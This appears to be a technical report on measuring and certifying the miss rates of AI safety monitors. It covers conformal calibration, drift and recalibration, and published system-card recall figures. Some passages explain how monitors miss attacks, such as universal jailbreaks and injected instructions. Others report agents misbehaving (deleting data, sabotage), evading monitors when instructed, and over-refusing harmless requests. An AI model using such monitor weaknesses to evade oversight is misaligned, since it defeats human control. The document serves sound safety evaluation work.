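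The monitored model can also change in response to the monitor, without any human attacker. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful replies a day and the monitor misses one of them. The developer then trains the model using the monitor's flags, which removes nine in ten of the harmful replies that the monitor catches but none that it misses. About eleven harmful replies a day remain, and the monitor still misses one, so the miss rate has risen from 1% to about 9%. The model is safer overall, but anyone who still relies on the 1% figure will underestimate the share of the remaining harmful replies that the monitor misses.

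Recent evidence suggests that newer models are harder to monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests AI models before their release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), those tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call a system monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it when it does something undesirable, and they add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

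The institute had expected a change in this direction. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how the oversight of AI systems was likely to change. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. This evidence does not show how much a particular monitor's miss rate has risen, but it is a reason not to carry a miss rate over from one model to its successor without a new test.

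### Keeping a claim current

A developer can do much to keep a miss rate up to date through continuous testing and recalibration. If the developer collects fresh dangerous cases every month, the earlier guarantees apply again each month to the population those cases came from. If the monitor catches all of 59 new cases, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate for that month is at most 5%. To have 95% confidence in all twelve monthly statements together, the developer needs 107 new cases a month, and the monitor must catch all of them.

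Statistical tests can also show when recalibration is due. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a test that works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The developer starts with a stake of 1 and ranks each newly found dangerous case's score among the earlier ones. The stake grows 5.5-fold if the new score is in the lowest tenth and halves otherwise. If the cases are exchangeable and there are no ties, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If a new kind of attack gets low scores, a few cases can be enough to pass 20, since two scores in the lowest tenth at the start raise the stake to about 30.

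Liang and colleagues combine drift detection with recalibration. Their method adds to its calibration set while the data look stable and updates the set when it detects a change. They bound the gap, summed over time, between the target coverage and the coverage of the prediction sets in use. This is closer to what a single deployment needs than a long-run average is. But the theory assumes that cases are independent and that the true answer is available after every prediction.

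The source of the new cases therefore matters more than how often the developer recalibrates. Suppose a monitor starts with a 5% miss rate, and every month the developer recalibrates it to 5% using only dangerous cases that it caught. Each new threshold misses 5% of the cases that the previous one caught, as well as everything the previous one missed. After twelve recalibrations, the true miss rate is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%, although the developer measured about 5% each time. To avoid this, the developer needs cases that reach the graders whether or not the monitor flagged them, for example from random audits, user reports or testers. Random audits come closest to measuring the real miss rate, but as calculated earlier, they need very large samples when dangerous cases are rare.

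Even with a good monthly test, a new attack can appear and spread between tests. Recalibration helps with gradual change and known attacks, but it can't limit the harm from the first use of a previously unseen attack. Frequent testing alone is therefore not enough where a single miss could be catastrophic.

Anyone who bases a claim on continuous testing has to report the test dates, the versions of the monitor and the monitored model, the threshold, and the tools the model could use. They also have to report where the dangerous cases came from, who or what labelled them, and whether any came from traffic the monitor had not flagged. If the test included attackers, readers need to know the attackers' budget and what the attackers knew about the monitor.

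The claim should also specify which changes would invalidate it. If a developer tests a monitor on 1 November and replaces the monitored model on 20 November, the result applies only to the old model, and the new one has no stated miss rate until someone repeats the test.

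## Experiments on calibrated language-model monitors

Researchers have tried these guarantees on classifiers for emails, conversations and agents' actions. Most of them calibrate once and then measure the miss rate on a test set, so their results describe only the one threshold they calibrated. To test a marginal guarantee, they have to repeat the calibration with different data and average the miss rates. To test a calibration-conditional guarantee, they need enough repetitions to count how often the true miss rate exceeds the limit. An experiment can refute an input-conditional guarantee by finding one type of case with a miss rate above the limit, but it can't confirm that the guarantee holds for every type.

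### False alarms in email screening

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) calibrated three language models that screen emails. They trained BERT, a small older model, on labelled emails, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing. They set each model's threshold using 2,000 legitimate emails and a 1% limit on false alarms, then tested it on 3,911 legitimate and 4,080 unwanted emails. For comparison, they also chose thresholds on a separate validation set without conformal prediction.

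| Model | Distinct scores | False alarms, ordinary threshold | False alarms, conformal threshold | Misses, ordinary threshold | Misses, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 43.6% |

Two other common methods, which rescale the scores before setting a threshold, gave nearly the same results as the ordinary threshold. All three were about 1.2 percentage points from the 1% target on average, compared with 0.5 points for conformal prediction. These averages count distances both above and below the target, and most of the 1.2 points comes from Claude.

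Tied scores may explain Claude's improvement. If many legitimate emails share the score at the 99th percentile, a threshold set there flags all of them. A developer could avoid this without conformal prediction by counting the false alarms at every possible threshold. The conformal correction for sample size doesn't explain the improvement, because with 2,000 calibration emails it allows 19 false alarms, where a simple 1% count would allow 20. Chance doesn't explain it either, because a threshold that flags 4% of legitimate emails would flag about 68 of the 1,705 in the validation set, far more than the 17 that a 1% limit allows.

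Ties also help explain why GPT-4o missed so much. It produced only ten distinct scores, so the conformal rule could only set a threshold far stricter than the limit required. When Bista and colleagues averaged the scores from three randomly varying runs of GPT-4o, they got 105 distinct scores. The miss rate fell to 26.8%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

The test set is large enough to check the thresholds themselves. BERT's threshold produced about 23 false alarms, which gives a 95% upper limit of 0.8% on its true false-alarm rate. Claude's produced about 31, which gives an upper limit slightly above 1%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore supports the 1% claim for BERT's threshold but not for Claude's.

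### A limit on false alarms allows any number of misses

GPT-4o's threshold met its limit while missing 44% of unwanted emails. Gao found a more extreme case with monitors for AI agents. These monitors use the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text, and Gao set their thresholds to limit false alarms with 95% confidence. In one experiment, the agent encountered instructions an attacker had planted in its data. One monitor scored a random unsafe run higher than a random safe run 92% of the time, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe run.

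This experiment also shows that a single calibration can reveal a false assumption. Gao calibrated another monitor on 100 harmless cases, setting a threshold that should have kept the false-alarm rate at or below 8.9% with 95% confidence. The monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 harmless test cases, the 18.7% mentioned earlier. Gao calculated that if the test cases had been like the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been only 0.17%, even allowing for an unlucky calibration. A difference between the two sets of cases is a much more likely explanation.

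In two other experiments, with 69 and 372 calibration cases, comparable monitors had miss rates of 2.0% and 8.7%, within a 10% limit. A fourth experiment had only 23 calibration cases. A 10% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 29 cases, so Gao's procedure set no threshold.

### Controlling misses instead

To limit misses, the developer of an email filter would calibrate on unwanted emails, but calibration would then no longer control the false-alarm rate. The results for Claude suggest how much false alarms could increase. The strictest threshold in the study that misses less than 5% of unwanted emails misses 3.0% of them and flags 6.0% of legitimate emails, while the conformal threshold flags 0.8% of legitimate emails.

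The mix of cases would matter too. Only 28.7% of the unwanted emails in the study were phishing, and the rest were spam. A filter held to a 5% miss rate across both kinds could miss up to 17% of the phishing emails.

Swapping the roles so that the guarantee covers misses also exposes it to attackers, because they write the cases it covers. Bista and colleagues point out that disguising a phishing email changes the detection rate but not the false-alarm rate on legitimate emails.

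*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) calibrates a classifier that flags citations in AI-written scientific text when the cited source doesn't support the claim. The data included 1,375 unsupported citations. With limits of 10%, 6% and 2% on the miss rate, the average miss rates over repeated splits of the data matched those limits.

The study also tested a 10% limit with only 25 calibration cases. Averaged over splits, the conformal rule missed 8%, while a threshold without the small-sample correction missed 15%. The expected rate for the conformal rule, from the earlier rank argument, is 2/26, or 7.7%. These averages support the marginal guarantee but don't show how often a single calibration exceeds the limit.

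Schirmer and colleagues controlled misses in a monitor that looks for wrong solutions to mathematics problems. They tested both a marginal and a calibration-conditional version, and the miss rate stayed under control at the chosen limits. Low limits led to many false alarms, especially on solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems. There were fewer false alarms on solutions by Mistral-7B, which solved 26%.

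Schirmer and colleagues link this difference to Claude's larger share of correct solutions. But the false-alarm rate is a share of the correct solutions, so having more of them can't raise it directly. Claude's mistakes may be harder to spot, and they are also rarer. On 1,000 problems, Claude would produce about 100 wrong solutions and Mistral about 740, so Claude's calibration set would be smaller and require a more cautious threshold.

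### One score or the whole history

Schirmer and colleagues limited false alarms in their main experiments. Their CRC Monitor uses only the current step's safety score. They compared it with e-valuator, an earlier method that trains a separate estimator for each step and combines all the scores so far into a running measure of evidence. Both methods used the same scores and calibration data.

A newsletter article, *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, gives approximate results for a 20% limit on false alarms. The last two columns show how much of the output the model had produced, on average, when the alarm came.

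| Data | Caught, single score | Caught, whole history | Alarm point, single score | Alarm point, whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm (harmful replies) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic Red Teaming (attacks by testers) | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The single threshold did as well as the history on three of the four, but on the testers' conversations it missed 68% of harmful cases, while e-valuator missed 46%. Its earlier alarms there are hard to interpret because the average includes only the conversations each method caught. A 20% false-alarm limit is also very loose. It would allow about 2 million false alarms in the earlier deployment with 10 million mostly harmless conversations.

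One version of the more complicated method, e-valuator, exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral's solutions when the limit was 5% or 10%. The guarantee assumes that the score distributions of correct and incorrect solutions are known exactly, but in practice the method has to estimate them from the calibration data.

### Recalibrating after a change in traffic

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests whether a monitor can adapt to new traffic without new labels. A detector compares recent scores with a stored sample and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. The system then reweights its calibration cases to resemble the new traffic.

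Leong applied this to four safety classifiers with a coverage target of 90%. For each prompt, the system returns a set of possible labels, which can contain "harmless", "harmful", both or neither. All 300 calibration prompts were harmless, and all 200 prompts used to measure coverage after each shift were harmful. Coverage after a shift is therefore the share of harmful prompts for which the set included "harmful".

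When the new traffic consisted of reworded harmful prompts, reweighting raised the coverage of DeBERTa, a small classifier, from 39.5% to 78.5%. The other three classifiers (Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma) gained at most 1.5 percentage points and stayed at 37% or lower.

The weights caused the failure. To estimate them, Leong trained a simple classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, using the 768 to 4,096 numbers that each safety classifier uses to represent a text. With so many numbers and only a few hundred prompts, the simple classifier separated old from new perfectly in the three failed cases. Every calibration prompt then got the same minimum weight, so the reweighting had almost no effect.

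Compressing each representation to 32 numbers raised coverage on a collection of public jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure whether compression restores coverage on the other shifts.

This experiment can't test any of the three guarantees for misses. The threshold was calibrated only on harmless prompts, so it gave no assurance about harmful ones even before the traffic changed. Leong acknowledges that the labels changed along with the wording and that the weighting method is a heuristic. A manual check also found that 14% to 20% of the reworded prompts were refusals by the model that was supposed to reword them, yet they kept the label "harmful".

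The shift detector also had a calibration problem. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless traffic came from several sources, including code and creative writing.

A monitor can also fail when its traffic stays the same. Leong limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens (word fragments) of output, and none of them returned a valid score in 100 attempts because they used all 16 on hidden reasoning. If the software treats an empty reply as a low default score, the monitor misses everything without any visible error. A miss rate measured with a high output limit therefore does not apply to a deployment with a low one.

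When calibration cases differ from deployment cases, collecting fresh labels is a more reliable fix than reweighting. The citation classifier's guarantee no longer held when the two sets differed in difficulty. Recalibrating on unsupported citations from deployment restored the guarantee but gave reviewers more flags to check.

### Large failures behind acceptable averages

*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) studies image classifiers rather than safety monitors, and their error rates don't carry over to AI monitoring. But the images belong to 1,000 labelled classes, so the study can measure differences between groups in far more detail than tests of monitors usually can.

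They calibrated three classifiers on 25,000 photographs with a coverage target of 90%, and repeated this over ten random splits. They then tested the classifiers on sketches of the same kinds of object. Average coverage was about 86%, but coverage of the worst class was about zero, and between 10% and 12% of classes had coverage below 70%. With 50 sketches per class, a class with a true coverage of 90% would almost never fall that low by chance.

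Even on new photographs, where there was no shift and the marginal guarantee holds, the worst class had a coverage of about 20%, which the average didn't show. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised this to between 52% and 55%. It didn't solve the problem on sketches, because a class's threshold on photographs poorly predicted the threshold it needed on sketches. Recalibrating each class on labelled sketches raised the worst coverage to 75%.

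Raising the target for average coverage helped little. At a target of 99.9%, the worst class for one classifier still had only 31% coverage on sketches, and the average prediction set contained 453 of the 1,000 classes. Accuracy on photographs hardly predicted which classes would fail, so a developer would have needed labelled sketches to find them.

Hu (2026) tested language models as moderators in *Safety-Flag* and found that miss rates differed widely between kinds of content. The benchmark combines seven safety data sets, each with about 100 harmful and 100 benign items. OLMo-2-7B, a general-purpose model, missed 54% of harmful items on average, but 16% on one data set and 94% on another. Two models built for moderation raised few false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

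Hu did not set thresholds to meet an error limit, so the benchmark can't test a conformal guarantee. Its results can still put an upper limit on a fixed moderator's miss rate for one kind of content. Gemma-2-9B missed none of the 100 harmful prompts in one data set, which gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 3.0% on its miss rate for prompts of that kind. On two other data sets it missed 13%.

"Calibration" also has a different meaning in this benchmark, where a model is calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Hu rescaled the general-purpose models' confidence and reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but this changed none of their decisions to flag or not. A moderator that is well calibrated in this sense can therefore still miss half of all harmful content.

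Small changes to the instructions can matter more than such corrections. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", Gemma's miss rate on a set of prompts that included jailbreaks rose from 12% to 30%. A stated miss rate therefore applies only to the exact instructions used in the test.

### How much results vary between calibrations

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) measures this variation most thoroughly, though on a different task. It calibrates a system that decides when a language model should withhold an answer that might be wrong. The study set a 6.5% limit on wrong answers and split one pool of problems into calibration and test sets 2,000 times. The standard deviation of the measured error rate was 2.6 percentage points with 50 calibration cases and 1.2 points with 500. With 500 cases, the average error rate was 6.41%, close to the 6.39% (32/501)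 that the rank formula predicts.

In a separate analysis of 5,000 splits, the system exceeded both of its main limits on wrong answers in 37% of them. It had also exceeded its limits in the original experiment, which used a single split. About one in eight of the 5,000 splits gave results at least as bad as the original, so a single failure of that size is weak evidence against a marginal guarantee. But the splits reuse the same problems, so they are not independent repetitions.

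Bista and colleagues measured how much BERT's false-alarm rate varied when they calibrated it on random subsets of their 2,000 legitimate emails. The standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails, as large as the average rate, and 0.3 points with 500. They report 0.0 for all 2,000, but only because every draw of that size contains the same emails. For fresh sets of 2,000 emails, the Beta formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

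Repeated runs of an experiment don't always use new calibration data. Davidov and colleagues used about 20,000 prompts to calibrate a lower limit on how many replies a model gives before a toxic one. Coverage stayed close to the 90% target in five runs, but all five used the same calibration prompts and differed only in random choices, such as which replies the model generated.

For this number of prompts, Davidov and colleagues' theorem guarantees at best about 87% coverage with 95% confidence, less than their experiment achieved. They also warn that the guarantee may fail for a group of prompts chosen for their especially low limits.

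Schirmer and colleagues report ten runs. Even if each run used a fresh calibration set and none exceeded its limit, ten runs would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of calibrations exceed the limit. That is too weak to confirm a guarantee that at most 5% do.

| Study | Calibration cases | Target | Result | What the design can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bista and colleagues | 2,000 legitimate emails | 1% false alarms | 0.1% to 0.8% | Three thresholds; marginal guarantee for BERT, roughly |
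| Gao | 23 to 372 harmless cases | 10% false alarms | 2.0% to 18.7% | Individual thresholds |
| Schirmer and colleagues | Not stated | Several limits on false alarms or misses | Within limits on average | Marginal guarantee; calibration-conditional only roughly |
| *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness* | 25 or more unsupported citations | 10% misses | 8% with 25 cases, 10% with many | Marginal guarantee |
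| Leong | 300 harmless prompts | 90% coverage | 19% to 98.5% on harmful prompts after reweighting | No guarantee for misses |
| Sharma and Dutta | 25,000 photographs | 90% coverage | 86% on sketches, about 0% for the worst class | Marginal guarantee on photographs; differences between classes |
| Hu | None | None | 8% to 54% misses | Fixed moderators, one data set at a time |
| Davidov and colleagues | About 20,000 prompts | 90% coverage | About 90% | One set of prompts |
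| *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* | 50 to 500 cases | 6.5% wrong answers | 6.4% on average with 500 cases | Marginal guarantee and variation between calibrations |

Across the studies, average error rates were close to the theoretical rates when calibration and test cases came from the same pool, but could differ from them when the source changed. For example, Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on one collection of legitimate emails and tested it on another, and the false-alarm rate was 2.1% instead of at most 1%.

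The two studies differ on how much conformal calibration improves on an ordinary threshold. In the citation study, the advantage disappeared at about 200 calibration cases, while Bista and colleagues found a large advantage with 2,000 cases. Both results can be right if the correction for sample size matters only in small samples but the handling of tied scores matters in samples of any size.

None of these studies repeats the calibration of a safety monitor often enough to show how much its miss rate varies. A data set of 1,375 dangerous cases, equal to the number of unsupported citations in the citation study, would be large enough to measure this. A developer could draw 99 cases for calibration, test on the other 1,276, and repeat this thousands of times. At a target miss rate of 5%, the theory predicts a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points between calibrations, and the limited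 size of each test set would contribute only about 0.6.

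## Miss rates published by AI developers

OpenAI publishes recall figures for several of its monitors in system cards, the safety testing reports that accompany its models. To interpret such a figure, a reader needs to know how many dangerous cases OpenAI tested, where the cases came from, and whether engineers had already used them to build the monitor. Few of the figures come with all of this information.

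### Four misses in 309 conversations

The best-documented figure comes from OpenAI, which reported 98.7% recall for the biological and chemical risk monitor it introduced with its models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. Testers spent about 1,000 hours trying to get dangerous biological information out of the models and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI then simulated the monitor's blocking on these conversations, and it missed four.

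Four misses in 309 cases give a 95% upper limit of 2.9% on the true miss rate, by Clopper and Pearson's method. The test therefore supports a claim of "at most 3%" but not "at most 1%", which would have required no misses on a set of this size.

The limit applies to conversations that similar testers would produce, and recognise as unsafe, when nothing blocks them. It also assumes the conversations are independent. The testers needed more than three hours per unsafe conversation on average, so anyone who found an approach that worked had good reason to reuse it, and the 309 conversations may contain far fewer than 309 different approaches.

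OpenAI warns that its simulation leaves out adaptive attacks, in which "attackers can try new strategies after getting blocked". The company relies on human monitoring to deal with these. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, an attacker who learned nothing from being blocked would still have a 50% chance of getting through within about 53 attempts, unless someone acted on the flags first.

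OpenAI doesn't state the monitor's false-alarm rate or whether engineers had adjusted the monitor using the test conversations. If they had, its miss rate on new conversations of this kind would probably be higher than in the test.

### Two stages tested on different data

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf. Its monitor for biological risks has two stages. A fast classifier picks out content about biology, and a slower reasoning model checks whether that content is dangerous. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives results for each stage. In the table, precision is the share of flags that are correct.

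| | Topic classifier | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tell biology from other topics | Tell dangerous biology from other biology |
| Test data | Text resembling real traffic, with synthetic labels | Difficult cases labelled by biology experts |
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

The monitor's overall recall could be much higher or lower than 80.4%, the product of the two recall figures, because the two figures cover different kinds of content. The 96.0% is a share of all biology-related content, including harmless content, while the 83.8% is a share of especially difficult dangerous cases.

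The published figures are compatible with the monitor catching 97.9% of dangerous conversations or at most 50%, depending on how those conversations are worded. It catches 97.9% if they are so full of technical terms that the classifier sends 99.9% of them to the reasoning model, which then catches 98% of those. It catches at most 50% if attackers disguise half of their requests so well that the classifier doesn't detect the biology.

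OpenAI chose the classifier's threshold to give a recall of at least 95%. If it measured the 96.0% on the same data, that figure mostly reflects the choice of threshold, as do the four misses among the 99 calibration transcripts in the running example. The "synthetic" labels presumably came from another model, so the classifier may share some of that model's mistakes.

The reasoning model's test set includes jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so it is harder than ordinary dangerous traffic. The miss rate on ordinary dangerous traffic may therefore be lower than the 16.2% measured on this set. But if engineers used the same jailbreaks to improve the monitor, its miss rate on new jailbreaks of similar difficulty may be higher than 16.2%.

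For every 100 dangerous cases in this set, the reasoning model flagged about 84, along with 46 harmless ones. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision in order to catch as many dangerous cases as possible. It doesn't say how many cases either test contained, so outsiders can't calculate a confidence limit. The card also lists a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both stages, which can't be the share of dangerous cases caught because the recall figures are much lower.

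OpenAI also checked whether it would catch attackers, as well as individual conversations, by running two days of testers' traffic through its enforcement process. Every tester active on those days was queued for human review and had their account banned. But the expert campaign had only 16 testers. Even if all 16 were active on those days, the 95% upper limit on the share of such attackers that the process misses would be 17%.

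### A monitor for misbehaving agents

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives its most detailed results for a monitor that watches the coding agents OpenAI uses internally. The monitor looks for misbehaviour by the model rather than misuse by people, and rates severity from 0 to 4. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which uses a similar scale, defines level 3 as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts that the monitor rates 3 or 4, so they will usually not read a serious incident that it rates 2.

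| Test cases | Missed, if only ratings of 3 or 4 count as catches | Missed, if a rating of 2 also counts |
|---|---|---|
| 21 real transcripts labelled level 3 | 2.4% | Not stated |
| 63 transcripts labelled borderline level 3 | 31% | 1.8% |
| Serious incidents of a type removed from the monitor's instructions | More than 50% | 5% |

On two benchmarks of staged sabotage, the same monitor missed 0.0% and 0.9%.

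OpenAI's 2.4% miss rate comes from only 21 transcripts. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each, so a recall of 97.6% corresponds to 205 catches in 210 runs. Treating the runs as 210 separate cases would give an upper limit of 4.9% on the miss rate, but repeated runs on one transcript don't test the monitor on other incidents. If the monitor had judged each transcript once, it would most likely have missed none or one, and the upper limit would be 13.3% or 20.7%, respectively.

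The 21 transcripts are probably not a random sample either. When OpenAI simulated internal use of GPT-5.5, the monitor gave a rating of 3 in 0.01% of cases. At that rate, someone reading transcripts at random would need to read about 210,000 to find 21 serious incidents. An earlier monitor or a user complaint probably revealed most of the 21, and recall may be lower for incidents that nobody noticed.

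For the 63 borderline transcripts, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 42% if they are independent. Some of these misses may be reasonable disagreements about severity, since the monitor rated nearly all the transcripts at least 2. Still, pooling the clear and borderline cases gives a miss rate of 24%, ten times the rate for clear cases alone, so the miss rate depends heavily on which incidents the developer counts as serious.

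OpenAI also tested how the monitor might handle types of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. For each incident, it deleted the relevant category, or nearly all the detail about that category, from the monitor's instructions and ran the monitor again. The monitor still rated 95% of serious incidents at level 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half at level 3, so reviewers would have missed more than half of them under the review process at the time.

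This experiment addresses the earlier problem of groups that nobody named. Its results may even be too optimistic, because a truly new kind of misbehaviour could resemble the remaining categories less than the removed ones did. OpenAI says it is developing further stages to flag unusual cases with lower ratings for reviewers.

### Recall on deliberately hard cases

OpenAI tested both stages of its misuse monitor for GPT-5.6 together. The overall recall was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. The test set mixed borderline or possibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour that hadn't appeared in real traffic.

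OpenAI also gives recall for users' prompts and for the model's replies. Overall recall is higher than either, so it can't be an average of the two. It probably counts a conversation as caught if the monitor flags the prompt or the reply. If all the figures for a subject describe the same conversations, they show how much the two checks overlap:

| Subject | Missed in prompts | Missed in replies | Missed in both, if misses were independent | Missed overall |
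|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

Checking prompts as well as replies halves the misses in biology but hardly reduces them in cybersecurity, because the prompt check also misses about 96% of the cases that the reply check misses.

The strength of the claim depends on the number of cases, which OpenAI doesn't state. If the biology set had 100 cases and the monitor missed five, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 10.2%. With 1,000 cases and 52 misses, it would be 6.5%. The cases are harder than typical traffic, so the monitor may do better in normal use.

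OpenAI also says in the card that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the family, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for previous models. This doesn't necessarily mean that recall rose much. Recall can't exceed 100%, so it could have risen tenfold on the same traffic only if the earlier safeguards caught at most 10% of the harmful activity. A lower threshold or a broader definition of what to block could explain much of the increase in blocking. OpenAI acknowledges that the new measures can inconvenience harmless users.

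A fixed test set also can't show how well the monitor withstands someone who keeps looking for gaps. AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds, with more information than a real attacker would have. In every round, often within hours, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, which are attacks that work for many forbidden requests. OpenAI worked to fix those AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to uncover similar ones.

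### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring for misbehaving agents to customers. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor reads an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem. OpenAI set the thresholds cautiously but warns that "it is still possible that the monitor may miss misaligned behavior", and that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes.

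Because of that delay, recall alone doesn't determine how much harm the monitor prevents. If a monitor flags 95% of harmful actions but a fifth of the flags come after the damage, it prevents only 76% of the harm. A developer publishing a miss rate for such a monitor would have to specify whether a late flag counts as a catch.

The protection also depends on how a customer connects to the model. OpenAI doesn't apply this monitor to one of its programming interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through another interface, the monitor can send an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation.

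OpenAI's monitors generally caught less of Astra's misbehaviour in adversarial tests, where OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, than in tests without that instruction.

Lower detection also makes the monitor's flag counts harder to interpret. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The monitor rated 73 of Sol's transcripts and 34 of Astra's at 3 or higher. Astra's lower count could mean that it misbehaved less or that the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour.

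Even if every flag was correct and the monitor caught all of Sol's serious incidents, recall would have had to fall to 47% for Astra for misses to explain the whole difference. That seems unlikely, because Astra also behaved better in tests that didn't rely on these flags. In simulated office work without extra safety instructions, for example, the rate of harmful outcomes was 18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra.

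In the same simulation, the monitor gave a rating of 1 or 2 to about 7,400 of Astra's transcripts (13.6%) and a rating of 3 or higher to 34. Reading all the lower-rated transcripts would catch more of the incidents that the monitor underrates, but it would multiply the reviewers' work by more than 200, which is impractical.

### Success rates of attacks on whole systems

Some developers and testers measure how often attacks succeed against a model and its monitors together. If a monitor checks the replies, an attack succeeds only when the model complies and the monitor then misses the reply:

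P( attack succeeds ) = P( model complies ) × P( monitor misses, given that the model complied ).

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured attack success rates using 10,000 synthetic attacks on a version of Claude. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, which suggests that they missed about 5.1% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. If the model had complied with only 20% of the attacks without classifiers, the same miss rate would have produced a success rate of about 1%. A low success rate can therefore come from a cautious model, a good monitor or both.

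With 10,000 attacks, the binomial upper limit on the 4.4% is about 4.8%. This limit treats the attacks as independent and does not account for people who invent their own. In Anthropic's public challenge, four of 339 participants got past all eight levels within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. That is only 1.2% of participants, but others can copy a universal jailbreak.

OpenAI's Astra card includes results from SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks. Astra with its safeguards failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 33.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

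The 33.8% for Sol is far above the 5.2% that OpenAI measured for the biology monitor on its own test set. SecureBio also counts refusals by the model as successes, which should make its figure lower if both tests used the same cases. The gap probably reflects different views of which requests are dangerous, and SecureBio notes that the replies it counted as failures varied considerably in risk.

Few published figures account for repeated attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed when attackers hide instructions in material an agent reads. The estimate was 8.5% of scenarios for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. A company can compare those 15 attempts with the number it expects.

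Other results include no failures but are weaker evidence than they seem. Four private organisations searched for serious jailbreaks in Astra and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. If we count each organisation as one case, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of comparable organisations that would find such a jailbreak is 53%.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.5's final safeguards blocked every confirmed high-severity jailbreak from its outside testing campaigns. OpenAI had used findings from those campaigns to check and improve the safeguards, so the result shows that the repairs worked on known attacks.

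### The guarantees these figures support

The next table shows the strongest statistical claim that each main figure supports. All upper limits assume that the cases are independent and that the developer hadn't used them to build or adjust the monitor.

| Monitor | Miss rate | 95% upper limit | Strongest supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, biology | 1.3% | 2.9% | A limit for this monitor on similar red-team conversations |
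| ChatGPT agent, topic classifier | 4.0% | Number of cases not stated | An approximate marginal guarantee for recognising biology |
| ChatGPT agent, reasoning model | 16.2% | Number of cases not stated | An estimate for one set of hard cases |
| GPT-5.5, clear incidents | 2.4% | 13% to 21% | A loose limit for incidents like these 21 |
| GPT-5.5, borderline incidents | 31% | About 42% | A loose limit for incidents like these 63 |
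| GPT-5.6, biology | 5.2% | Number of cases not stated | An estimate for one set of hard cases |
| GPT-5.6, cybersecurity | 19.4% | Number of cases not stated | An estimate for one set of hard cases |
| Claude with *Constitutional Classifiers* | 4.4% of attacks succeed | 4.8% | A limit for model and classifiers together on similar synthetic attacks |

An upper limit from a test set applies to the monitor the developer tested, so it gives the same kind of assurance as a calibration-conditional guarantee. The limit for o3 and o4-mini is the most useful of these because it describes one monitor and comes from a reasonably large number of human-made attacks.

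OpenAI describes choosing a threshold to reach a target recall only for its topic classifier. This resembles split conformal prediction without the correction for sample size. But any guarantee applies only to recognizing biology, so the classifier could meet its target while missing a disproportionate share of dangerous requests.

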